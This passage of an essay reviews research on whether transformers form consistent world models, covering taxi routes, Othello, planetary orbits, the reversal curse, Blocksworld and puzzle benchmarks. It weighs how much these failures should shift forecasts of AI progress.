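The compression test is harsh because a model fails a pair if it treats even one of 30 continuations differently. A model with an independent 2.3% chance of doing so on each continuation would pass only half the pairs (0.977³⁰ ≈ 0.50), so a middling score can come from a model that is consistent nearly all the time.

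### Taxi rides in Manhattan

The main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The researchers wrote each taxi ride as a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions, and trained transformers to predict the next direction. They made three sets of rides. Two used real pickup and drop-off points, one with the shortest route and the other with the shortest route after adding random traffic delays. The third contained random walks through the streets.

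All three models did extremely well by the usual standards. On new trips, 97% of the routes from the model trained on shortest paths were the shortest possible. The new measures gave a different impression:

| Training rides | Next turn legal | Location decoded | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
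| Shortest paths with traffic | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model would have scored 100% for compression if the test had covered only the next turn, because its inconsistencies appeared further along the route.

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a street map from 6,400 of this model's routes, adding a nonexistent street only when a route required one. Some streets on the map were labeled northwest but ran east, and others could exist only as flyovers. As a control, they inserted random mistakes into correct routes at the model's error rate. The map from those routes looked much more like Manhattan, so the model's errors weren't just random.

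The random-walk model's advantage probably comes more from the variety of its routes than from its size or amount of training text. It had about 17 times as many weights as the shortest-path model and 39 times as much training text. But the model trained with traffic delays was equally large and had 14 times as much text as the shortest-path model, and it was no more consistent than the shortest-path model. A model trained only on efficient trips has no examples of how a driver recovers from a wrong turn.

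The scores also depend on the 1% cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.01%, the random-walk model scored 0.79 for compression and at least 0.97 on both distinction measures, which is much closer to a correct map. The shortest-path model still scored 0.36 for compression and 0.29 on both distinction measures. The case against the models trained on efficient routes is therefore solid, but the case against the random-walk model depends partly on the cutoff.

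### Detours

An inconsistent map might not matter if the model still gives routes that reach the destination. To test this, the researchers replaced some of each model's turns with random legal ones and let it continue. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

| Training rides | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
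| Shortest paths with traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The fall from 99% to 69% implies that the model failed on nearly all rides that included a detour. An average ride in the shortest-path data has about 38 turns, so if 1% of turns are detours, only about a third of rides include one.

Later work confirms that models learn a city poorly from this kind of training data. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* repeated the shortest-path experiment with 1,000 trips and again got 69%. Training the model to predict eight tokens ahead, and tying those predictions to its own later activations, raised this only to 73%, while compression rose from 0.11 to 0.14.

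The random-walk model had more room to improve. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained one for six passes through the data because they found the original study's single pass wasn't enough. Compression reached 0.65, and 85% of routes remained valid with detours on three-quarters of turns. Also training the model to predict its own next activations raised these figures to 0.71 and 95%.

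A model trained with another of the methods they compared scored only 0.32 on the compression test, yet 87% of its routes survived the detours. So a model can do badly on that test and still handle detours, which were supposed to show why compression matters.

### What the random-walk model gets wrong

*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) found a good map inside the random-walk model. At one layer, a probe identified the taxi's location with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. Another probe predicted with 89% accuracy which intersection a legal turn would lead to, so the model represents the streets as well as the intersections.

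They also "teleported" the taxi to test whether the model used the map. Each of 200 test cases had two intersections that were one move from the same destination but required different turns to reach it. With the taxi at one intersection, the researchers edited the model's activations to represent the other. The model then made the turn that suited the false location 93% of the time, and it never did so without the edit.

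The model produced such a strange map because it packs more than 4,500 intersections into a space with about 244 main dimensions, so their representations overlap. The signal for the taxi's true location is usually strong enough that the overlap doesn't matter. But it weakens on long rides that are still far from their destination, which are very rare in training and much more common in the tests. Signals for other intersections can then interfere, and the model makes a turn that would have been legal at another intersection.

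Interventions supported this explanation. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct location after every move, compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69 and success on a hard version of the detour test rose from 63% to 72%.

They also questioned what the compression test measures. Of the 146 pairs of routes they examined, 94 failed the test, but in every case the model had located the taxi correctly at the end of both routes. When they moved the destination further away but kept the routes the same, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. Many failures therefore came from the difficulty of the remaining trip rather than from an error in locating the taxi at its start.

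So the random-walk model has an accurate map but sometimes loses track of the taxi's location. That is still a failure of consistency, and strengthening the location signal removed only part of it. This defense also doesn't apply to the models trained on efficient routes, in which researchers could locate the taxi with 90% accuracy at only 13% to 17% of intersections. (The 91% and 92% in the earlier table count positions along test rides, so busy intersections are counted many times.) A forecaster can't tell from a low compression score alone whether a model has a bad map or has trouble using a good one.

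### Othello games and seating plans

The Othello network trained on random games passed these tests almost perfectly, scoring 0.98 for compression and at least 0.99 for both kinds of distinction. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression and 0.27 for distinction recall. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of moves with random legal ones, 97% of the random-game network's games were still valid, compared with 5% of the championship network's. The championship network had seen far fewer games, so the difference in results may be due to the quantity of training data as well as its variety.

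The success of the random-game network also suggests that a bag of heuristics can be almost perfectly consistent within the game.

The study's only test of general-purpose language models used puzzles about three people in three seats. The state is the set of seating plans that the statements so far allow. "A is in seat 1" and "B is in seat 2" leave the same plan as "A is in seat 1" and "C is in seat 3", so a model should accept the same further statements after either pair. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements determined the whole plan, but it scored only 0.21 for compression and 0.56 for distinction recall. Qwen 1.5 110B had the best compression score of the eight models, at 0.53.

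This test is strict too. The researchers tried five further statements per pair, so a model that randomly misjudged 16% of statements would score about 0.21. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so the result shouldn't change a forecast made now.

### The inductive bias probe

In 2025, Vafa and colleagues proposed the *inductive bias probe* to test whether knowledge carries over. The simplest case is a walker on a line with five positions. The walker can step left, step right or stay put, and can't step off either end. A model first learns to predict the walker's moves. The researchers then

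1. assign each position a label of 0 or 1 at random,
2. fine-tune the model on 100 sequences of moves, each with the label of the position where the walker ends up,
3. record the labels it predicts for new sequences, and
4. start again from the original model with new random labels, 100 times in all.

A learner that generalized by position would need only one example from each of the five positions to label everything else correctly. The first of the probe's two scores measures how consistently sequences that end at the same position get the same label. The second measures how independently labels vary between sequences that end at different positions. On both, 1 is perfect and 0 means the model does no better than an uninformative one.

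The transformer always chose a legal move for the walker, but it scored 0.48 and 0.68 on the probe. A transformer that had never seen the walker before fine-tuning scored 0.27 and 0.74. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one step at a time and updates a running summary, scored much higher, at 0.78 and 0.92. The transformer's low scores are surprising because this task is about as easy as state tracking can be.

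For Othello, the labels depended on the board, and training on the game didn't help the transformer. It scored 0.70 and 0.62 with that training and 0.71 and 0.84 without it.

### Boards that allow the same moves

The Connect 4 example suggests why. Predicting the next legal move often doesn't require knowing the exact state, so training may lead a model to group states that allow the same moves. Vafa and colleagues found signs of this in Othello. The transformer scored 0.46 at separating different boards with the same legal moves, and 0.63 at separating boards with different legal moves. They also fine-tuned Mamba, another kind of network, to output the whole board. It frequently produced a wrong board that had exactly the same legal moves as the real one.

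The taxi model does something similar. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the intersections into 104 groups by which turns are legal. For 91% of intersections, the model's representation was closer to the average of its own group than to that of any other. They see this as an advantage because a model that confuses two intersections in the same group will still make a legal turn.

Knowledge of Othello did carry over to some new tasks. Training on the game raised the transformer's accuracy from 75% to 96% at saying which player had more discs on the board, and from 86% to 97% at saying which half of the board held more black discs. A model that does badly on the inductive bias probe can therefore still have learned something useful for other tasks, even though it doesn't generalize according to the exact board from only 100 examples.

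### Predicting orbits without gravity

The best-known experiment in the 2025 study tested whether a model that predicts the motion of planets would learn Newton's laws. The researchers simulated solar systems with up to ten planets and recorded each planet's position at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, gave every bin its own token, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were excellent, with an R² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets hadn't moved.

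In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's state consists of its mass, its star's mass, and its position and velocity relative to the star. The inductive bias probe showed little sign that the model based its generalizations on this state. The model often made similar predictions for planets in very different states and different predictions for planets in similar ones.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

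F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between planet and star, and G is a constant. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so an orbit reveals little about the size of this force. To make the test fair, the researchers included two correct forces from every test system in the training data. Only the distance then varied within a system, but the model's predictions still didn't follow Newton's law.

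To see what rule they did follow, Vafa and colleagues used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran it on the model's predictions for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. Two of them were

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁))

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

The first doesn't depend on distance. As a check, the same program found Newton's law all five times when applied to predictions from a simple method that had access to the true state.

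Vafa and colleagues concluded that the model behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But a formula like the second one could equally be the program's best fit to scattered errors. The experiment is good evidence that the model's predictions didn't come from Newton's law, and weaker evidence that they came from any law.

An appendix reports a smaller experiment with three commercial reasoning models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet orbiting a star, along with the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict it for the rest. The prompt called the forces "outcomes" and didn't explain what they were. Most of the predictions for the five solar systems were poor.

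All three models could certainly have stated Newton's law if asked, so this tested whether they would recognize when to use it. But the prompt also required them to write out all 450 numbers in one answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether they failed to think of gravity or failed to carry out hundreds of calculations.

### How a transformer can learn Newtonian forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to the 7,000 bins. At the start of training, each bin's token is represented by a random list of numbers, so neighboring bins are no more alike than bins at opposite ends of the solar system. The model has to learn from data which bins are close together. In Vafa's trained model, a linear probe could recover coordinates from the tokens with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit turned into four blurry clouds. A model that can't measure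 distances accurately is unlikely to be able to compute a force that depends on distance.

To study this effect on its own, they trained small models on a point swinging back and forth along a line. For V bins and D training tokens, the quality of the learned map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins therefore took about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map.

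An alternative is to give the model coordinates as ordinary numbers. But the model makes each prediction from its own earlier ones, so small errors built up and the simulated planets fell into the sun or flew off into space. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so the model learned to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, it predicted orbits better than the best version with bins, whatever the amount of training data.

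The model still hadn't learned Newton's law. When it was given 100 past positions, its activations encoded the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). This suggests that it predicted orbits as Kepler did, by fitting an ellipse and continuing around it.

The last change was to let the model see only the two most recent positions. Now the force had an R² of 0.999, and the dimensions of the ellipse fell to about 0.9. A little arithmetic shows why this helps. Over a short interval Δt,

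next position ≈ 2 · (current position) − (previous position) + (acceleration) · Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the effect of gravity. Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1 at speed 1, and Δt is 0.2. It was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0). A straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it toward the star at (0, 0) with an acceleration of 1, which subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate and gives (0.980, 0.199), correct to three decimal places. With only two positions, computing the force is a simple way to make a good prediction.

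The repair is less complete than the title *From Kepler to Newton* suggests. Liu and colleagues showed only that the force is decodable, and they didn't repeat the inductive bias probe. They also gave every star the same mass, while the masses in the original study varied tenfold. If the mass were unknown, two positions wouldn't be enough to determine the star's pull, so the model would need a longer window.

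### A design fault or a missing idea?

Giving a model coordinates as numbers and adding noise to them are ordinary engineering, and neither requires any knowledge of gravity. Limiting the model to two positions is harder to describe that way, because Liu and colleagues chose that limit knowing that Newton's equations need only the current position and the one before it. The model with the long window predicted orbits more accurately, so a developer who cared only about prediction would have kept it and ended up with a model that fits ellipses.

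The orbit experiment is therefore poor evidence that transformers can't learn physical laws. If ellipses are the best way to predict an orbit, a model may well learn ellipses. The experiment is better evidence for the narrower claim that training a model to predict doesn't necessarily lead it to the explanation that would be most useful for other tasks.

Whether this supports the new-idea hypothesis depends on who can supply the missing preference. Someone who didn't know Newton's laws could train models with several windows, try each on a few new tasks, and keep the one that adapts best. That takes no fundamental new idea, and an AI system that runs experiments could do it too. Chatbots also have a shortcut here because their training text already contains Newton's laws, so the worry is more serious for laws nobody has written down yet.

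### Fractured and entangled representations

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) suggests that such problems could be widespread. Its *fractured entangled representation* hypothesis is that the usual way of training networks tends to split a single concept into separate pieces that work in different contexts (fractured) and to mix up things that should be independent (entangled). In an image generator, for example, the neurons that change a person's hair color might also change the leaves in the background. The paper compares fracturing to badly organized software, in which programmers have copied the same logic into many files.

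Their evidence comes from tiny networks that each produce one picture, such as a skull. One network came from Picbreeder, an open-ended search that evolved networks without a fixed goal. The researchers then used standard training to make another network produce the same picture. The evolved network built the skull from a few tidy, reusable parts, but the trained one didn't. Changing a single weight was also much more likely to alter the picture in a sensible way in the evolved network than in the trained one.

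If large language models have the same fault, they should struggle most where training data is sparse, including at the edge of human knowledge. That would matter a great deal for forecasts of AI that does original research. But extending the finding from one skull image to language models is conjecture, and there is at least one counterexample. Kumar and colleagues use addition as an example of a concept that training might fracture, but Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B has a shared mechanism for it.

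### No results for today's frontier models

Nobody appears to have published a compression, distinction or inductive bias test of a 2026 frontier model. The closest recent work, *World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), had eight language models keep a simulated world running by coordinating events and carrying their consequences forward. Scores fell steadily as the researchers removed prebuilt structure from the world, and every model was worst at checking what had caused what. The results show a weakness in keeping track of a world, but the test doesn't compare different routes to the same state or measure how a model generalizes from a few examples.

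One reason for the gap is that the full inductive bias probe requires fine-tuning a model 100 times, which Vafa and colleagues couldn't do with commercial models. Their smaller experiment with planets would be easy to repeat because it used only five solar systems per model. But a frontier model that can write and run code might calculate the distances and try a few formulas. Success would then be likely under both the current-approach and new-idea hypotheses, so it would hardly change a forecast. A failure would be more surprising and deserve more attention.

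## Failures to combine known steps

A language model can know every fact and operation a problem requires and still fail to combine them into the right answer. *Compositional generalization* is the ability to solve new problems by combining known parts or steps in ways that training didn't include. Answering "What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?" requires combining two facts: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. Multiplying 47 by 36 takes more steps: 47 × 6 is 282, 47 × 30 is 1,410, and the two add up to 1,692. Someone who knows the one-digit multiplication table, how to carry, and the order of the steps can multiply numbers of any length.

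A language model can combine steps silently, within the single pass through its layers that produces the next token, or it can write down each intermediate result and read it back on later passes. The number of layers limits how many steps can follow one another silently, as it did for Othello-GPT. Written reasoning can continue for as long as the model has room to write. The best-known failures from 2023 to 2025 occurred in both silent and written reasoning, and the two kinds of failure have different implications for a forecast.

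### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has n steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent of one another,

P(success) = pⁿ

A model that gets each step right 95% of the time has a 0.95¹⁵, or 46%, chance of completing 15 steps. According to *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken used this kind of argument to explain why models failed at long tasks. They concluded that if reliability is the only problem, further scaling should solve it. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to argue that long chains of reasoning in language models tend to fail.

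| Accuracy per step | Success over 15 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 46% | about 14 steps |
| 99% | 86% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 693 steps |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the manageable task about ten times as long, so the formula alone doesn't favor the pessimists.

Mistakes lower the success rate on multi-step problems less when they cluster in certain problems than when they occur at random. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on half of all problems and gets 90% of steps right on the other half. Its average accuracy per step is 95%, and its success rate over 15 steps is (1 + 0.9¹⁵)/2, or 60%. If every step instead had an independent 5% chance of error, the success rate would be 0.95¹⁵, or 46%.

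Self-correction makes a bigger difference. Let ε be the chance of a new mistake at each step and r the chance that a model which has gone wrong gets back on track. The probability of being right after n steps is then

sₙ = (1 − ε)·sₙ₋₁ + r·(1 − sₙ₋₁)

With ε = 0.05, this gives 46% after 15 steps if r = 0 and 80% if r = 0.2. The 80% figure holds for any longer task, because new mistakes and repairs balance at r/(r + ε).

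Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Faith and Fate* that the chance of failure approaches a limit exponentially fast as tasks get longer, and that this limit is close to 100% if r is much smaller than ε. They considered that assumption reasonable because a model that continues from a wrong intermediate result would reach the right one only by luck. This reasoning describes a model that never checks its work, but later models trained to reason in writing do recover from some mistakes. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Thinking* that, on puzzles of medium difficulty, such models often tried wrong solutions before reaching the correct one. On the hardest puzzles, though, the models often fixated on an early wrong answer, as they would if r were near zero.

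Alaswad and colleagues also tested language models on FLUX, a new game defined by written rules. The models won about 11% of games, while agents trained by reinforcement learning won about 79%. But the agents had practiced in a simulator built from the rules and could see the exact game state, while the language models worked from text. The result shows that practice and a reliable record of the state help, which is a weaker claim than the paper's title suggests.

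### Multiplication and logic puzzles

*Faith and Fate* tested three kinds of problem: multiplication, logic puzzles in which clues determine who lives in which house with which pet, and choosing numbers from a list to get the highest sum without choosing two that are next to each other. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time. Accuracy on all three fell to nearly zero as the problems grew.

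Dziri and colleagues tested whether lack of practice explained this by fine-tuning GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. The model became almost perfect at the problem sizes it was trained on but failed at larger ones. Training on fully worked solutions had the same result, as did a $50,000 run that continued far past the point where accuracy had leveled off.

The models seemed to rely partly on partial computations from their training data, since correct answers were more common when the data contained the same ones. Some digits can also be found without the full calculation. For example, 47 × 36 must end in 2 because 7 × 6 is 42. When a model multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit ones, a size it hadn't trained on, 82% of its correct final answers followed written work with at least one mistake, so the written steps can't have been the whole source of those answers.

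These experiments are good evidence about training in which a model imitates worked examples. They don't cover reinforcement learning that rewards a model for reaching correct answers through its own written reasoning, which became common afterward. A model that can run code also doesn't need to do multiplication itself. The remaining worry is whether models can learn a procedure on small problems and apply it to much larger ones, and block-stacking puzzles have since provided a better test of that.

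### Facts that work in one direction

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports a failure that involves only a single fact. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented people, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each fact. Given the description, the model produced the right name 96.7% of the time, but given the name, it produced the right description only 0.1% of the time. For facts taught with the name first, the model given the description assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

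Next-token prediction on "A is B" rewards a model for producing B after A, and never for producing A after B, which helps explain this failure. GPT-4 showed a similar gap on real facts. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. The GPT-4 result is less certain because nobody outside OpenAI knows what its training text contained, and the model may have learned to avoid questions about private individuals.

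The reversal curse doesn't affect facts given in the prompt. GPT-4 easily inferred "B is A" when the prompt stated "A is B", so its difficulty was in retrieving the fact from its weights in the reverse direction. A model that can search documents can often avoid this problem.

Changes in training also help. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained by a different method, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored zero, and that a modified fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both directions, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact, and got far better results on reversal tasks. Because these are adjustments to known methods, the reversal curse is poor evidence that AGI requires a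 fundamentally new idea, though a model with ordinary training may still have the weakness.

### Combining two facts without writing

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found features for Texas that became active partway through the computation and helped produce "Austin". When they replaced these features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model therefore combined two facts in a single pass, without writing out the intermediate step, though a more direct route from Dallas to Austin also operated alongside.

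One traced example doesn't show how often models combine facts successfully. In 2024, Sohee Yang and colleagues tested models on questions designed to rule out shortcuts, in cases where the model knew each fact. The best models combined the two facts about 80% of the time when the intermediate answer was a country, but only about 5% of the time when it was a year. Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans fine-tuned models on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts learned from separate documents unless they wrote out the intermediate step. When one of the facts was real, they sometimes succeeded without writing it out.

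Newer models are better at combining facts without written reasoning. Around the start of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt tested this with questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered about 60% of two-fact questions and 34% of three-fact questions, while the original GPT-4 correctly answered about 10% and 4%. Every model was close to chance on four-fact questions. Greenblatt also estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could solve, without written reasoning, half of the math problems that take a skilled student about three and a half minutes, although a model supplied the estimates of human time.

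Silent reasoning is therefore improving but remains shallow. This matters little for whether present methods can reach a milestone such as the superhuman AI researcher, because an AI researcher can take notes. A failure in silent reasoning should change that forecast only if the model also fails in the same way when it can write out its reasoning.

### Blocksworld under false names

In Blocksworld, a classic planning problem, a planner rearranges stacks of labeled blocks one block at a time. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested language models on 600 problems with three to five blocks. The best model without special training in reasoning, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6%. The paper then disguised the same problems by replacing the words for actions and facts with unrelated ones, and no model without that training solved even 5%. Telling GPT-4 how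 to translate the disguised words back raised its score only to 10%.

This looked like strong evidence that models were recalling familiar examples, and it was a major reason for eggsyntax's original doubts about general reasoning. Then OpenAI released o1-preview, which had learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. With random strings in place of words, it still solved 37.3%. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports a similar gap on delivery problems, with 94% for the ordinary version and 52% for the disguised one.

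o1-preview had clear limits. It solved only 23.6% of a set of larger problems with 6 to 20 blocks. It recognized just 27% of impossible problems as impossible, and gave a complete but useless plan for 54% of them. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved every problem in the original set in about a quarter of a second each.

The disguise was also more confusing than necessary. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* points out that the disguised problems used phrases such as one object "feasting" another, which conflict with the English a model has learned. The random strings would confuse most people too. A low score on these problems doesn't separate difficulty with planning from difficulty with the wording.

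Later models do much better on the disguised problems. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 newly generated tasks in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The models could not use tools. In the disguised version, random strings replaced every meaningful name.

| Planner | Ordinary tasks solved, of 360 | Disguised tasks solved |
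|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini's written reasoning showed that it consistently recognized a familiar problem behind the random strings in four of the domains, including Blocksworld, and never in the other four. But in those other four it solved 134 disguised tasks, compared with 141 ordinary ones, so recognition can't explain most of its success. It still did much worse than conventional planners in some domains. In one about planning routes for rovers, it solved 16 of 45 tasks, while the planners solved 28 to 34.

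Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, asked how good such plans are. In their main tests, every block that the goal required stood in a different tower. If a planner needs k of these blocks, and dᵢ blocks sit on top of the i-th one, the shortest plan has

2·(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) + 2·(k − 1)

moves. The first part clears away the covering blocks and the second builds the new tower. Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for some problems with more than 100 goal blocks, which take several hundred moves. It also found them after the researchers had rewritten the puzzle as an abstract graph problem, though on this version it began to fail now and then at about 90 goal blocks and failed consistently after 150.

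Gemini's written reasoning contained evidence of step-by-step simulation, and the problems were so large that it was unlikely to be recalling stored plans. But clearing and stacking blocks is a simple procedure. When the researchers put two goal blocks in each tower, so that the order of clearing mattered more, Gemini's valid plans were usually 25–35% longer than necessary. It seems to have had a good procedure for the simpler puzzle but an inefficient one for the harder version.

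### School mathematics with the numbers changed

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) looked for the same reliance on familiar examples in school mathematics. They turned 100 questions from a popular test into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. They also made versions with extra clauses, some adding a step and others irrelevant.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two added clauses | Irrelevant clause |
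|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data. They gave two reasons from tests that changed only the names and numbers in the questions: scores usually fell, and scores varied between the 50 sets of questions.

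The variation is weak evidence. If a model has a 79.1% chance of getting any question right, its score on 100 questions will vary by chance with a standard deviation of 4.1 points, and Gemma's scores varied less than that, with a standard deviation of 3.0. The drop in scores is also uncertain, because 100 original questions give only a rough estimate of a model's ability. Ivanova and colleagues argue that the study used the wrong statistical test, and Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the drops aren't statistically significant under the alternative test. However, 21 of the 25 models had original scores well above their average on the new versions, so some may well have seen the original questions in training.

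The added clauses are a better test of whether a model can combine steps. They roughly halved Gemma's score but didn't lower o1-preview's, so by late 2024 a model that reasoned in writing had largely overcome this failure.

The irrelevant clauses had the largest effect. One question describes a man picking kiwis over three days and mentions that five were smaller than average. Models subtracted those five from the total. This is a real mistake, but mainly one of deciding which information matters. A student who expects every number in a school problem to have a purpose might make it too. The newest model tested was o1-preview, so the results don't show how today's models would do.

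### Puzzles that became too long

The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking* brought these questions to a wider audience. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In another, River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is present.

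Every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero once the puzzles were large enough. Near that point, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them a correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi or a checkers puzzle didn't help.

Critics argued that the tests' design caused some of these failures. The Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 disks take at least 32,767. A model limited to 64,000 tokens would have fewer than two tokens for each move. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that several models, asked instead for a program that prints the 15-disk solution, wrote one with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) notes that the original tests also included River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, which can't be solved with the three-person boat the models were given.

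Shojaee and colleagues revised the study, dropping River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. The main result held, because the models had started to fail on much smaller puzzles. On the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 255 moves, the models typically made their first mistake around move 40. Most models failed River Crossing with only three pairs, when the solution takes 11 moves. The researchers suspect that examples of that puzzle are rare on the web.

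Claude 3.7 Sonnet's error rate per move must have risen as the puzzles grew. An early first mistake doesn't by itself show this, because with a constant 1% chance of error per move, the first mistake would come after about 100 moves on average, however many disks there were. But at that rate, 27% of attempts at a five-disk puzzle would fail, and the model solved those almost perfectly. A rising error rate is harder to dismiss than a shortage of tokens.

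The program test and the move-by-move test measure different abilities. Writing the program may require only recall, since the Tower of Hanoi is a textbook exercise. Listing every move requires keeping track of the disks over many moves, which people also do badly. The ability to choose and write a suitable program is probably more relevant to forecasts about AI that does research.

A newer study, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026), still finds sharp drops in accuracy. It tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy often fell by more than half past a certain size, which differed between puzzles. The researchers argue that genuine step-by-step reasoning should get worse gradually, so a sudden collapse suggests brittle rules of thumb.

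That doesn't follow for puzzles like the Tower of Hanoi. A solver that used the right procedure and made one random slip per thousand moves would complete 77% of eight-disk puzzles, 36% of ten-disk puzzles and 2% of twelve-disk puzzles. Accuracy would fall this quickly because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. GPT-5 produced a valid plan with 1,729 steps in one of Corrêa and colleagues' tasks, so it can at least sometimes produce long sequences of correct moves.

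### Which failures could still change a forecast

The failures fall into three groups according to what has removed them so far.

| Status | Failures |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning or tools remove them | Combining two separately learned facts silently; reversing a fact that the model can look up; long multiplication; listing every move in the Tower of Hanoi |
| Later models largely removed them | Small Blocksworld problems; most of the loss from disguised names; school mathematics with extra steps |
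| They persist in models tested in 2026 | Sharp drops on very long problems; wasteful plans when goals interfere; weak results in some planning domains |

Failures that disappear when a model can write or use tools can't distinguish the current-approach hypothesis from the new-idea hypothesis, because the current approach includes writing and tool use. Failures that later models overcame were weaker evidence than they seemed at the time. Their disappearance somewhat favors the current-approach hypothesis, but forecasters who already know how well today's models write software will learn little more from it.

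Only persistent failures could still distinguish between the hypotheses, and most of the present ones do so poorly. *Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality* explains why by analogy to sorting. Insertion sort, a simple method, can sort a list of any length, so a skeptic who names a length it will never manage is wrong in principle. But its running time grows with the square of the length, while that of better methods grows much more slowly. Similarly, failure on a large puzzle can't show that language models are incapable of solving it, and at most suggests that they use their resources inefficiently. It is more useful to measure how fast the resources needed for a correct answer grow as problems get harder, and whether that growth slows from one generation of models to the next.

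For example, suppose models have a 90% chance of still failing on very long puzzles in 2026 if the current-approach hypothesis is true, and a 95% chance if a new idea is necessary. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95, and observing the failure lowers the 65% forecast used earlier by about 0.6 points. A failure on short problems that persisted through several generations of models, with written reasoning and tools, would deserve much more weight. If the two probabilities were 30% and 60%, it would lower the forecast by 8.1 points. None of the failures in the table clearly meets that description.

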